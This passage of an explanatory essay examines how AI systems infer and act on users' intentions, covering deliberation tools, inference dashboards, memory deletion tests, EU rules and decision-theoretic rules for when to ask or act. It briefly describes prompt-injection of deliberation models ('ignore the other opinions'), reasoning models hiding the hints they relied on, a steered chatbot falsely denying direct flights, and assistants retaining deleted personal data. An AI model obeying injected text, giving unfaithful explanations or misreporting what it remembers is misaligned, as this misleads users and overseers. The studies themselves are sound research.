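A third design, Aditya Adiga's *Live conversational threads*, maps a spoken conversation rather than producing a group statement or a vote. Each box on the map summarises one thread, and arrows show how topics led to one another. Anyone who senses that a remark matters can mark it on the screen or by saying so aloud. Later, another person can describe their interests and ask an AI model to turn the marked idea into something they can use, such as a diagram or a mathematical proof.

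Adiga built the tool mainly for research conversations. Two researchers might mean different things by "deception", and a single definition would lose part of what each had in mind. The tool is supposed to keep the original idea available and produce a different version for each use. He hopes it will help people "stay with ambiguity a little longer" instead of letting a chatbot resolve it for them.

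The tool grew out of a wider programme led by a researcher named Sahil and explained by Abram Demski in *What, if not agency?*. The programme aims to build AI that people use like a robotic suit, to do more themselves, rather than a robot that acts for them. AI would stay in the background and connect people with one another. One sceptical reader of the explainer asked how this would work as AI becomes more capable, since he often wants it to just do the work. Another feared that software custom-made for each user would make it harder to trace who was responsible for what. Demski doubts the programme's prediction that AI will be slow to develop a capable drive for self-preservation. These doubts concern the programme, and the tool could be useful even if the prediction is wrong.

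There is little evidence about the tool itself. Adiga describes an early prototype that people tried at two retreats, and reports no evaluation. The tool's map is also an interpretation, because a model determines where each thread ends and how to summarise it. If five residents each receive a personal version of their meeting, fitted to their own concerns, all five may approve, but of different things. Bratman and Gilbert both require people to know what they share, so at some point the group needs a common text.

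In a fair test, researchers would give some groups the map and others ordinary minutes. A week later, they could ask the members what they had decided and what they had left open, and compare their answers.

| System | What people do | What the system supplies | How people accept or reject the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | Write opinions and critiques | Draft statements and predicted rankings | They rate and rank the drafts |
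| Habermolt | Give an interview, then may leave the rest to an agent | Opinions, rankings and statements | They can edit or withdraw their agent's work, but silence leaves it in place |
| Live conversational threads | Talk and mark what matters | A map, and versions of an idea for later use | They must decide by some other means |

### Can members make a predicted agreement their own?

The main objection to the first two designs is that people who reach agreement through predictions have not learned from one another or answered each other's arguments. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* makes the related point that AI should support the human and relational parts of democratic participation. Someone who has had to defend a position to a neighbour knows what the neighbour would have to give up for it, and may feel bound by the outcome even after losing.

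Supporters can reply that the alternative is often no deliberation at all. Tessler and colleagues describe how patients, doctors and other Americans spent 20 years reworking the rules for allocating donated kidneys, which produced a fairer system. They also cite the political scientist James Fishkin, who identified a three-way conflict between including many people, hearing them equally and having them think an issue through. Elections do well on the first two and citizens' assemblies on the last two. A machine that could read a million opinions might do better than either.

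This is still a hope, because the Habermas Machine experiments used groups of about five, who could have talked to one another. Tessler and colleagues argue that newer models could take in a thousand opinions at once, but that would not necessarily help a thousand people understand each other. Each member would still read a single statement, in which their own contribution might be only a few words.

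The other reply is that members ratify the result. This is a good answer, but a limited one. Trade unionists vote on deals that their officers negotiated, and citizens approve constitutions that they did not write. Gilbert's joint commitment depends on people openly expressing their readiness to be bound, regardless of who drafted the words. If the five residents read the machine's statement and each tells the others "I'm in", they have a joint commitment, even though the machine used a prediction to select the text.

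Ranking drafts falls short of this. The Habermas Machine always returns a winner, so a resident who dislikes every statement still helps to choose one. Her ratings would show her dislike but could not block the winning statement. People can also approve text carelessly. In Yang's experiment with the imaginary investment, people asked for a letter cancelling the deal, and most of those who received one suspending it still sent it. A resident approving one statement among dozens might be no more careful.

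A text can also win approval because it is too vague. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement and found that the statements agents were most likely to recognise as their own tended to be less specific about who should do what. Language models, not the users, made these judgements. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) provides some evidence from people. When AI agents joined human groups developing shared expressions, the groups could converge strongly on more abstract ones, which might look like ordinary consensus from outside.

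This matters because an intention has to guide further planning. The residents could all sincerely approve statement B, to improve bicycle storage while respecting drivers' needs. If the builder then asked how many parking spaces to remove, the residents would find they had not decided. Predicting more accurately what they would approve might only have delayed that discovery.

### Who was missing, what was merged and who can say no

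Before treating such a text as its decision, a group would have to check who was left out. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study in which people, especially those sceptical of AI, were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI facilitated it. If the sceptical residents stay at home, a unanimous statement shows only what the others think. With voting agents, a person may be counted but poorly represented, as the conservatives in the Brazilian data would have been. The group would therefore need to know how accurate the agents' predictions are for each part of its membership, as well as overall.

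The group would also have to check what the system merged. Two residents who write that the courtyard "isn't safe" might mean cars in one case and burglars in the other, and a summary could combine their concerns into one complaint that neither made. Members can catch this only if they can compare the statement with the opinions behind it. The comparison would also help expose cheating. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) studies attacks in which a participant writes text that manipulates the model into amplifying one view or suppressing another. For example, a participant might write "ignore the other opinions", which a human mediator would presumably dismiss but a language model might obey.

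Finally, the group would have to settle who may reject the text before anyone sees a draft. If a majority can adopt it, the minority should be able to record that they did not agree, or the text will imply a consensus that doesn't exist. If every member has a veto, one person can block everyone else. Which rule is better depends on the decision. The group has to choose the rule itself, because even if a system predicted which one the members would prefer, it would need their consent to use that prediction. In the couple's case, either person can say no, and the assistant could help them by suggesting that they talk.

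## What must people see and be able to change to check an inference?

Residents who read a statement drafted for their group can at least compare it with what each of them wrote. The woman with the job offer can't do that, because she never told her assistant that she wanted to accept. She sees only a finished letter. She can delete it, but she can't tell whether the assistant misread an email, mistook a bad mood for a plan or overlooked a likelier explanation. Lanier said a profile users could see and edit would satisfy him. To edit such a profile well, she would also need to know how the assistant arrived at each line and how it uses that line.

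### From evidence to action

Before an assistant acts on an inferred intention, it selects evidence, interprets it, decides how confident to be, sets aside other interpretations and chooses what to do. A mistake at any of these steps can lead to the same outcome.

| Step | What the woman should see | What she should be able to change | What can go wrong if it is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The complaints, the enquiry to the letting agent and the free weeks, with links to the originals | Remove an item, or say what it was really about | The enquiry was for her sister, and nobody finds out |
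| Interpretation | "You want to leave your job", kept apart from the emails themselves | Reword it, reject it, or keep it out of some uses | A guess becomes a fact about her in every later task |
| Confidence | How sure the assistant is, and whether it thinks she has decided | Mark the question as undecided | A hunch and a firm decision lead to equally fluent letters |
| Rejected alternatives | "You are finding out whether you could afford to move" | Restore one, or add one that is missing | She judges the conclusion by itself, and it sounds right |
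| Action | That the assistant drafted an acceptance and no refusal, and which inference led to it | Undo it, or ask for the result without the inference | The inference affects results she never connects with it |

A system can show her the first two rows only if it keeps what a person said separate from what it concluded. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does this, called the Reflective Layer. It extracts plain observations from someone's exported ChatGPT history, draws inferences from them, and links each inference to the user's own messages. In one example, a user asks for help with a sick-leave note and mentions that she can still send some client work that night. The tool infers, with 78% confidence, that she may feel under pressure at work while ill.

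Eighteen regular ChatGPT users rated 215 such inferences about themselves and judged 77% of them accurate. One error occurred when a participant pasted in the description of a job they were applying for, and the tool attributed a detail from it to them. Someone who saw only the resulting statement would know it was wrong, but not which text had caused it.

People need to see the conclusion as well as the evidence. *Beyond PII* (2025) points out that many privacy tools cover only what users type, but a language model may be able to guess their age or occupation from a favourite restaurant or workplace jargon. The woman could approve every email on the list and still object to what the assistant inferred from them.

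In ChatGPT's stored memories, an interpretation can look very close to the evidence behind it. When a user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana". That is a reasonable guess, but the user might have been choosing music for a friend's party. Dash and colleagues had a language model compare each memory with the user's full history. The model rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Users see all of these memories written in the same confident style.

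People also want to do more with an inference than correct it. In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, one participant wanted to tell the system, "Like, I only asked you one time." Others accepted that an inference was true but wanted to limit its use. Participants rated 166 inferences as accurate but considered 23 of them not worth the system knowing. On a five-point scale, their comfort averaged 3.75 when the AI company used an inference, 2.58 when advertisers did, and 2.34 when outside services acted on it. An edit box that offers only "true" or "false" doesn't let someone mark an inference as true but withhold it from a recruiter.

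To judge a machine's confidence figure, people need to see which alternatives it considered. The machine that watched the manager open summaries became far less confident that he preferred them once its hypotheses included his being in a hurry. If it had shown him only its first, high figure, he could not have known what it had left out. An assistant should also report its own confidence separately from how settled a person is, because it may be quite sure that the woman leans towards accepting while she is nowhere near a decision.

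People won't check all this for the greeting in an email, and a long list of alternatives could lead a user to want things she didn't want before. Checking still requires the system to keep a record, which few systems do, but most of that record can be one click away.

### What 198 systems let people edit

Ram and colleagues looked at how published systems handle users' aims. They searched the ACM Digital Library for papers from eleven human-computer interaction venues between January 2016 and August 2026 and found 1,352 records. Two of them screened the titles and abstracts and read 375 papers in full. They kept 193 and added five they already knew. They coded each system on six properties, or *facets*, of the aim it acts on. All six draw on philosophical work on mind, action and meaning, including Bratman's.

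| Facet | What it describes | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Grain | How concrete the aim is | A distant goal, a specific operation, or a movement to copy |
| Gap | What is missing from it | Underconstrained, underexpressed, indeterminate, or nothing |
| Commitment | Whether the system treats it as a wish or a decision | Desire or intention |
| Explicitness | How directly the user expressed it | Explicit or implicit |
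| Provenance | Who determined it | The user, the system, or both |
| Temporal scope | How long the system goes on acting on it | This turn only, with fading influence, or until someone revises it |

Users of these systems can rarely see or change the aim the system has inferred, and usually correct the output instead. If the woman deletes a sentence about how much she looks forward to the new role, she fixes only that letter, and the assistant may express the same enthusiasm in its next message to the employer. Ram and colleagues propose that a system show users its interpretation and let them correct it, so that later outputs reflect the change.

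The systems also seldom record the *provenance of intent*, meaning which parts of an aim came from the user and which from the system. One exception is CoExploreDS, a design tool that marks who wrote each part as the aim takes shape. The record matters most when the user picks from options the system offers, because different options would have led her to a different aim. Ram and colleagues warn that people who repeatedly accept suggestions can come to believe the ideas were their own, which they call *induced* intent. If the woman tells her partner she has always wanted to live by the sea, a record might show that the phrase first appeared in a draft the system wrote.

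Commitment is the facet that systems neglect most. Almost none distinguish a tentative wish from a decision, and they act on whatever the user communicates. ChatGPT's memories have a similar weakness. Dash and colleagues found desires in 73% of the entries with psychological content and intentions in 16%. But one of their examples of an intention reads "User wants to focus on improving self-regulation." A person or program reading that note later could not tell whether the user had made a plan to do this or only wished to.

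Ram and colleagues give no counts for these findings, so "rarely" and "almost none" are their summaries. They coded published descriptions rather than trying out the systems. After a joint trial on 50 papers, one person coded each remaining paper. They also left out systems that mainly supply recommendations or analysis, so their results describe research tools for creative work such as writing, coding and design, and don't show how shops or video sites treat users' aims.

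### Reading a chatbot's picture of its user

Stored notes are in English, but a chatbot also encodes information about its user in the numbers it computes while processing a conversation. Two earlier papers had suggested showing such internal information to users, but neither had tested how users would react. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built a working dashboard called TalkTuner for Llama-2-Chat-13B, an openly available model from Meta.

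They first had language models write 13,900 conversations between a chatbot and users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They fed these to the chatbot, added a line such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the 5,120 numbers that made up its internal state at that point. Then they trained *linear probes*, simple formulas that estimate from those numbers whether the user belongs to a given group:

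probability = σ(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ₅₁₂₀x₅₁₂₀)

Each x is one of the chatbot's numbers, each θ is a weight learned from the examples, and σ turns the weighted total into a probability between 0 and 1. If there were only two numbers, 0.5 and −1.2, with weights 2 and −1, the total would be 2.2 and the probability 0.90.

At best, the probes were right in 98% of test conversations for age, 97% for status, 96% for education and 94% for gender. These figures overstate the probes' ability, because the language model that wrote the conversations was told to make sure they reflected traits such as the user's gender, so a probe could score well by recognising stereotypes. When real people later tried TalkTuner, its accuracy for age, gender and education reached 78% after six turns. Averaged over all turns, it was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women.

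A probe might also pick up information that the chatbot never uses. To check this, the researchers changed the internal state and looked at the answers:

new state = old state + N × direction

The direction points towards a group such as "high status", and N sets how far to move along it. In the two-number example, subtracting 2 from the first number would lower the probability from 0.90 to 0.14. In the actual experiment, Chen, Wu and colleagues trained separate probes to find the directions, because these changed the answers more effectively than the reading probes did. They wrote 30 questions for each attribute and generated two answers to each question, one for each of two contrasting users. Another model, GPT-4, matched the answers to the right users in 93% to 100% of cases.

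When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it falsely claimed that no direct flights were available. A real traveller would have had no reason to connect that claim with a guess about her income.

Nineteen people then used TalkTuner to get advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They tried a plain chatbot, a version that showed what it had inferred about them, and a version that also let them change those inferences. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses and saw on the display that the chatbot had classified him as female. When he set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot shortened a ten-day Maldives itinerary to eight days. Three participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male.

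Most participants strongly wanted to see the display (average rating 6.1 out of 7), and the controls averaged 6.0. Five found it uncomfortable to see the chatbot's guesses about them, though some who disliked the idea preferred a visible guess to a hidden one. The sample was small and highly educated, mostly students or researchers, so the ratings may not hold for other users.

Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to the accuracy of the display. That could mislead them, because a chatbot that guesses someone's age correctly can still be wrong about flights. Everybody in the study also knew their own age and gender, so they could recognise a mistake at once. The woman could not check a probe for "wants to accept the offer" this way while she was undecided.

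### Later dashboards

Newer designs are meant to cover more than demographics. *Steerable Chatbots* (2025) makes the same kind of change to a model's internal state to fit a user's preferences, and compares several ways for users to control it. In one, users move a slider during the conversation, and in another, they calibrate the strength before the conversation starts. A third adjusts the setting automatically from the sentiment of the user's latest message, which saves effort but lets users change the setting only through how they word their messages.

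*Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a mock-up of a TikTok-like feed. Users can set how much their searches, clicks, friends or demographic details count, and whether recent or long-term behaviour matters more. A coloured icon on each video shows which kind of data contributed most to its recommendation, and a diary links what the user did to changes in the feed. The 19 people who tried it said these features helped them understand how their actions influence recommendations. But the app was only simulated, so we can't tell from their reactions whether the controls would change a real feed as they expected.

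Giving people more information does not always lead them to make more changes. *Neural Transparency* (2025) tested a display meant to help people anticipate how a chatbot they were designing would behave. People with the display wrote an average of 1.64 different prompts, compared with 1.58 for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those with the display may have been satisfied with their first version, or unsure what to do with the information.

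*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) proposes something more ambitious, a "Latent Mirror" for models that have interacted with a person for months or years. It would find what the model assumes about the person's recurring behaviour, trace each assumption to past conversations and internal features, and let the person suppress it. It could show the woman that "avoids conflict" was affecting every draft. The Latent Mirror is still only an idea, and TalkTuner was less accurate with real users, which suggests it would be hard to get right.

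### When the explanation is not the reason

A language model can give a convincing explanation that leaves out what affected its answer, so asking the assistant why it wrote the letter would be much simpler but not a reliable check. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an early test of this, in which researchers added a misleading cue to the examples they gave models, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers. The models followed the cue, but their step-by-step reasoning never mentioned it.

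Newer models that reason at length before answering still do this. In a 2025 test by Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using a hint in about 25% of the cases where it had relied on one, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in about 39%. Another study, discussed in *Lie to Me*, found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though it used only one kind of hint.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the view that a missing hint makes an explanation unfaithful. It examines cases where a model changed its answer after reading that a Stanford professor favoured a different one, and argues that the model's reasoning can be faithful without naming the professor. A model may also mention a hint that had no influence on it, so searching the text for the hint can mislead whether or not the hint appears.

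People also give accounts that leave out what prompted their reasoning. A friend's remark might lead the woman to look up rents in the new city and decide based on them. If she then mentions only the rents, her explanation isn't false. But someone checking an assistant needs to know what prompted its reasoning. If a recruiter's message prompted it and the explanation lists only her complaints about work, she can't tell that a stranger influenced the draft.

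A safer design records the evidence as the system works, instead of asking the system to explain its inference afterwards. But the system may still link to emails that had little effect on the result. If it links to a letting agent's email, for example, the user could remove that email and ask for the inference again. If the system reports the same confidence as before, the email probably mattered less than the system claimed. A single repeat would not be conclusive, because a language model's output varies from one run to the next.

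A faithful explanation can also fail to improve people's judgement. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. *JudgmentLens* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied an explanatory tool for Chinese court judgments that links each interpretation to the passage behind it. Sixteen readers without legal training finished their tasks faster with the tool than with an ordinary PDF. They also felt that they understood the decision better, but their scores on a comprehension test did not differ reliably, so the feeling alone does not show that they did. With so few readers, the test could have missed a real improvement, and saving time is useful in itself.

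### Defending a choice one did not make

A well-known experiment suggests that the woman's agreement with the assistant's reasons, after reading them, may not confirm the inference. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues in Sweden showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

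People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. In most of the other cases they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Johansson and Hall called this *choice blindness*.

Later studies extended this finding beyond faces. Shoppers who chose between two jams often failed to notice when researchers gave them the other one to taste again, even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit. In 2012 Hall and colleagues secretly reversed some of people's answers to a survey about moral questions. When asked to explain the reversed answers, more than half of the participants argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. In a 2018 study of political opinions, changes in people's views produced this way were still measurable a week later.

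These experiments misled people about something they had just said. An assistant usually tells the woman something she has never said, so she has even less to compare it with. But a job in another city matters more than a choice of jam, and someone who had firmly decided to stay would surely notice a letter accepting the job. Choice blindness is most worrying when people have not decided, or when they care about details they didn't put into words. For example, most of Yang's participants who received an altered letter sent it.

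A user's approval is therefore weak evidence that an inference was right, and some of the best available figures rely on it. The 77% accuracy in the Reflective Layer study comes from people rating statements about themselves. Some statements described facts, such as a person's occupation, that people could judge with confidence. Others described personality traits or habits, and people may have agreed with these just because they sounded plausible. Approval would be stronger evidence if people had written down their own answers before seeing the system's.

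Researchers could also test whether people can reject a wrong inference. They could show a user two equally fluent statements about what she wants, one based on her own mail and one on somebody else's, without telling her which is which. If she recognises herself in both, her approval is weak evidence that either is right. This test would suit research better than a product, since few people would want their assistant to mislead them on purpose.

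### Controls in today's products

Several assistants now let users read and delete what the assistant remembers. According to *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, OpenAI promised on its help page in early 2026 that "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers". A list of memories gives users some control over the conclusions a system has stored, if the list is complete and deleting an entry works.

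*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested both conditions on five assistants in June and July 2026. The researchers invented two people and had them chat with the assistants. Each had 83 personal details, in categories such as health, family and finances, that were unusual enough that an assistant was unlikely to guess them. The researchers then compared the memories that users could see with what the assistants revealed when asked specific questions. Finally, they deleted everything and asked again.

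| Assistant | Details in visible memory | Details revealed by specific questions | Answers that still revealed a detail after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 71.1% | 26.7% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 48.2% | 13.4% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 25.3% | 0.6% |
| Copilot | 0% | 34.9% | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 0% | 30.1% | 0% |

The table covers conversations in which the personas never asked the assistant to remember anything. On average, specific questions brought out details that were missing from the visible memory, equal to 21% of the full list. Claude's list had no such gap, though one appeared when the personas pasted in text containing phrases such as "remember this". After deletion, Gemini revealed nothing in direct answers but revealed some details in response to indirect prompts. The details that other assistants still disclosed included health problems and family estrangement.

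These percentages are rough because they come from only two personas, and the researchers could not look inside the assistants to find out where the details came from. But if the percentages are even approximately right, the woman could delete "wants to leave her job" from the visible list and think she had corrected the inference, while another copy kept influencing her drafts.

Recommenders offer cruder controls. Google and Facebook let people see the interests their advertising systems have assigned them, and studies reviewed by Monteiro and colleagues found that users were often surprised by their profiles and sometimes changed them. Wu and colleagues describe many of the controls platforms offer for their feeds as blunt, such as clearing a viewing history or turning personalisation off.

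Tests of these controls have given mixed results. Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, studied YouTube in 2022 with data from more than 22,000 volunteers. Pressing "Not interested" prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations, and "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%. A 2024 study by Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick used automated accounts and found that "Not interested" removed 88% of unwanted videos from the home page, though it had little effect on the suggestions beside a video. These results could both be correct, because Mozilla counted recommendations that resembled a video its volunteers had rejected, whereas the later study trained accounts on one topic and then tried to remove that topic from their recommendations. In a survey for the 2024 study, 44% of users did not know that the "Not interested" button existed.

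### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act makes some of these controls compulsory. Article 27 requires online platforms, except those run by small firms, to explain in their terms and conditions the main criteria their recommenders use and why some matter more than others. They must also state any options users have for changing those criteria. If a platform offers several versions of a feed, users must be able to switch between them directly where the feed appears. Article 38 also requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling.

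These duties cover only part of what someone needs to check an inference. A platform can comply with Article 27 by stating that it considers viewing time and followed accounts, without telling a particular user that it thinks she wants to move house. Article 38 lets her opt out of the inference but gives her no way to correct it. Both articles of the Digital Services Act concern recommenders, so an assistant that drafts a letter would probably fall outside them. Data protection law gives people more access to the evidence. The ChatGPT users studied by Dash and colleagues, for example, used their right to a copy of their personal data to obtain their records.

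The European Commission has enforced the two articles mostly through investigations and negotiated commitments. In June 2025 it made promises by the shopping site AliExpress binding, including one to make its recommender more transparent. In February 2026 it opened proceedings against the fashion retailer Shein, partly over the same duties. Its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned other matters, including the site's paid blue checkmarks and researchers' access to data.

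In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, a Dutch court ordered Meta to give Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram a simple and lasting way to choose a feed without profiling. Meta had offered such a feed, but its apps switched back to the profiled one when users closed them or moved to another section. The court treated this as a breach of users' right to choose freely, so a control may not be enough if it keeps resetting itself.

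Even a lasting switch to a chronological feed doesn't undo the algorithm's earlier influence, because people may keep following accounts it led them to, as they did on X. The chronological feed will show posts from those accounts without any further profiling. Neither article requires the platform to tell users which accounts they found on their own.

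## When should a tool ask, suggest, act or hold back?

Visible evidence and an edit button help only if the assistant leaves people time to use them. Before the woman sees its inference that she probably wants to accept the job, the assistant has to choose whether to send the letter, ask her about it, suggest something or do nothing.

### Horvitz's rule

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Eric Horvitz (1999) treated the choice between acting, asking and holding back as a decision under uncertainty. Two years earlier, Shneiderman and Maes had debated how much control users should give up, and Horvitz wanted to combine automation with visible controls. His program LookOut read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that she would want to schedule a meeting. It had learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. Depending on the probability,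 LookOut filled in an appointment, asked whether she wanted one, or did nothing.

Let p be the probability that the user has the goal. Each response has one utility if she has the goal and another if she doesn't. Its expected utility is the average of the two, weighted by p and 1 − p. The utilities in this table are only illustrative:

| Response | She has the goal | She doesn't | Expected utility |
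|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 | p |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.1p |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 | 1 − 0.6p |

Asking is slightly worse than acting when she wants the appointment, because the question interrupts her. But if she doesn't want one, a question is much easier to dismiss than an appointment. The rule is to choose the response with the highest expected utility. If the program could only act or do nothing, it would act once p exceeded 1 − 0.6p, which happens at 0.625. Adding the option to ask replaces this threshold with two:

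do nothing or ask: 1 − 0.6p = 0.7 + 0.1p, so p = 0.43

ask or act: 0.7 + 0.1p = p, so p = 0.78

The program holds back below 0.43, asks between 0.43 and 0.78, and acts above that.

The thresholds depend on the circumstances. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when someone is concentrating on other work, which raises the threshold for acting. When someone is in a hurry, doing nothing does more harm, which lowers it. Lowering the threshold under time pressure suits scheduling appointments better than making career decisions. As the woman's deadline approaches, her assistant would become more likely to step in, just when she may most need to think.

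If LookOut couldn't tell which day a message referred to, it avoided a bad guess by showing the whole week and leaving the rest to the user. It also waited longer before offering help with a long message, because Horvitz had found that people took longer to be ready for help. Users could set the utilities or the thresholds themselves, much as they could with Maes and Kozierok's email agent. Horvitz did not report testing whether these thresholds made people better off.

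### Adding a cost for taking the decision away

The utilities in the table measure how well the result suits the user, so they leave out displacement. One remedy is to subtract a cost, c, whenever the program acts without asking, whether or not it guessed right:

threshold for acting = (0.7 + c)/0.9

With a penalty of 0.15, the program needs a probability of 0.94 before it acts. Raising the penalty to 0.2 raises that threshold to 1, so the program never acts unasked.

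But this protection weakens as questions become more annoying. Suppose the user is driving, so an interruption lowers both utilities for asking by 0.2. Even with a penalty of 0.2 for taking the decision, the program would again act at 0.78. A company that wants its assistant to seem effortless could justify a large penalty for questions, and its assistant would then take more decisions. If some decisions should stay with the user however inconvenient that is, the designers need a rule that forbids the program from taking them, like the rule that stops a solicitor from accepting a settlement without instructions.

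A penalty for displacement also doesn't help if p, the probability that the person wants something, has no meaning. When LookOut reads a message, "she wants a meeting on Tuesday" is usually true or false. But if the woman hasn't made up her mind, "she wants to accept" is not yet true or false, so p doesn't measure anything, even though the assistant will still produce a number for it.

Designers could add a third possibility, that the user is undecided. Suppose the assistant gives a probability of 0.5 to "has decided to accept", 0.1 to "has decided to decline" and 0.4 to "undecided". Suppose also that if she is undecided, doing nothing is worth 1, acting is worth 0, and asking whether to accept is worth 0.4 because the question might push her. The expected utilities are then 0.70 for doing nothing, 0.63 for asking and 0.50 for acting, so the assistant does nothing. Without the third possibility,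 it would divide the other two probabilities by 0.6, get 0.83 for "wants to accept", and send the letter.

This repair needs evidence about whether she has decided, and her mail may contain little of it. Someone who asks three friends for advice is probably undecided, but someone who says nothing may or may not have decided. The value of 0.4 also depends on the question's wording, because "Have you decided?" should influence her less than "Shall I accept?"

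### What a question is worth

Horvitz gave asking a fixed utility. *Value of Information*, a 2026 paper on communication between people and AI agents, instead calculates the value of each possible question from what the answer would change. *Value of Information* (2026) defines it roughly as follows:

value of a question = expected value of the best action after the answer − value of the best action now

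The agent asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it, and asks nothing if no question's value exceeds that burden. With the utilities in the first table and p = 0.5, the best choice without asking is to do nothing, which is worth 0.7. A truthful answer would let the agent respond correctly either way, which is worth 1, so the question is worth 0.3 before subtracting the burden of asking. At p = 0.9, it is worth only 0.1. A question is worth nothing if every answer would lead to the same action.

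*Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses a related calculation, based on expected regret, to model when people themselves ask for clarification or just act.

Sometimes an agent can learn as much by acting and letting the user correct it as by asking first. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses a version of the assistance game in which the agent compares the benefit of asking with the benefit of acting and perhaps being corrected. In the paper's tests, this method completed more tasks, matched users' preferences better and asked fewer questions than the alternatives. It relies on users correcting what is wrong, but most of Yang's participants who received an altered letter sent it anyway.

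Questions are usually more useful early in a task. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes an agent that spends 30 steps building a quarterly report before finding out that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. A question at the second step would have prevented the wasted work. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) likewise argues that handing a decision to a person helps most before the agent commits to a course of action, because side effects accumulate afterwards.

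The same paper describes a rule under which a machine defers to an expert if its own expected loss is greater than the expert's expected loss plus a penalty for asking. The rule suits medical scans, where there is a correct diagnosis to find. In the case of the job offer, it would treat the woman as a source of accurate answers about herself. She is a poor source while she is undecided, so the rule could let the machine decide for her.

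People have only so much attention for questions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies agents whose tasks all compete for one person's time. An agent that searches for missing information itself leaves the person free to help with other tasks. If it does ask, it can work on other things while it waits for an answer. Searching makes sense for a missing invoice number, but not for a decision the person hasn't made.

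Human input can be worth the interruption. In *HAS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents working with different levels of human participation, GPT-4.1 succeeded at 13.3% of research tasks without human interaction and 66.7% with a higher level of participation. In another setting, the user volunteered prepared information at a fixed point, and some tasks went worse because the information came too early or distracted the agent. Current assistants probably ask too few questions, given their low scores on HumanAgencyBench. Sturgeon and colleagues accept, however, that experienced users may prefer an immediate answer based on a guess.

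Ram and colleagues distinguish taking the initiative from shaping what the user wants. A system can take the initiative without shaping what the user wants by asking a clarifying question, and it can do the reverse by silently filling in a default. A default start date in the acceptance letter might therefore influence the woman more than an open question would.

### Showing the choices

Shneiderman, who argued for direct manipulation in the 1990s, now proposes replacing some of the guessing with visible options. In *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models* (2026), he objects that chatbots start with a blank box, which gives little guidance to someone with a half-formed aim. He says ChatGPT has 25 built-in styles, but most users don't know about them and so are unlikely to ask for them.

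In his design, the user types a request in ordinary language, and a panel beside it offers buttons for the goal, style, tone and format. She can tick "résumé", "concise" and "optimistic", then change her choices after seeing the result. People find it easier to recognise an option than to recall one, and booking sites already offer choices this way. AI can still recommend settings and choose defaults, but the user sees them.

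A panel for the job letter might offer "accept", "decline", "ask for more time" and "negotiate". This would be much better than a finished acceptance, because it would remind the woman of responses that the draft left out. But the panel's designer decides which options to include, and if none of them fits, she may pick the nearest one. If a box is already ticked, the tool is still guessing what she wants, although she can see the guess.

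Shneiderman argues for the design without reporting a test of it. He also quotes a disagreement with the information scientist Chirag Shah, who accepts that AI is a tool but thinks "just a tool" understates its effects, because AI, unlike a hammer, can change what people believe they know. Shah suggests a competition to build a search interface that is useful and measurably better for learning than a blank prompt. Such a competition would be a good test of control panels and could include people who don't yet know what they want.

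### Answering before seeing the machine's answer

A tool can also require people to think before it shows them anything. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with pictures of meals. Participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that had a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

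Some of the 199 participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Others used one of three designs that the researchers call *cognitive forcing*. They had to answer before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer, or wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. The table compares the averages for the two kinds of design with working alone:

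| Measure | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it picked the wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the best replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Cognitive forcing made people less likely to follow bad suggestions about meals, but when a suggestion was bad, they still did worse than people who had no AI. It did not improve their results overall, so they probably also rejected some good suggestions. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the study doesn't show that answering first works better than a delay.

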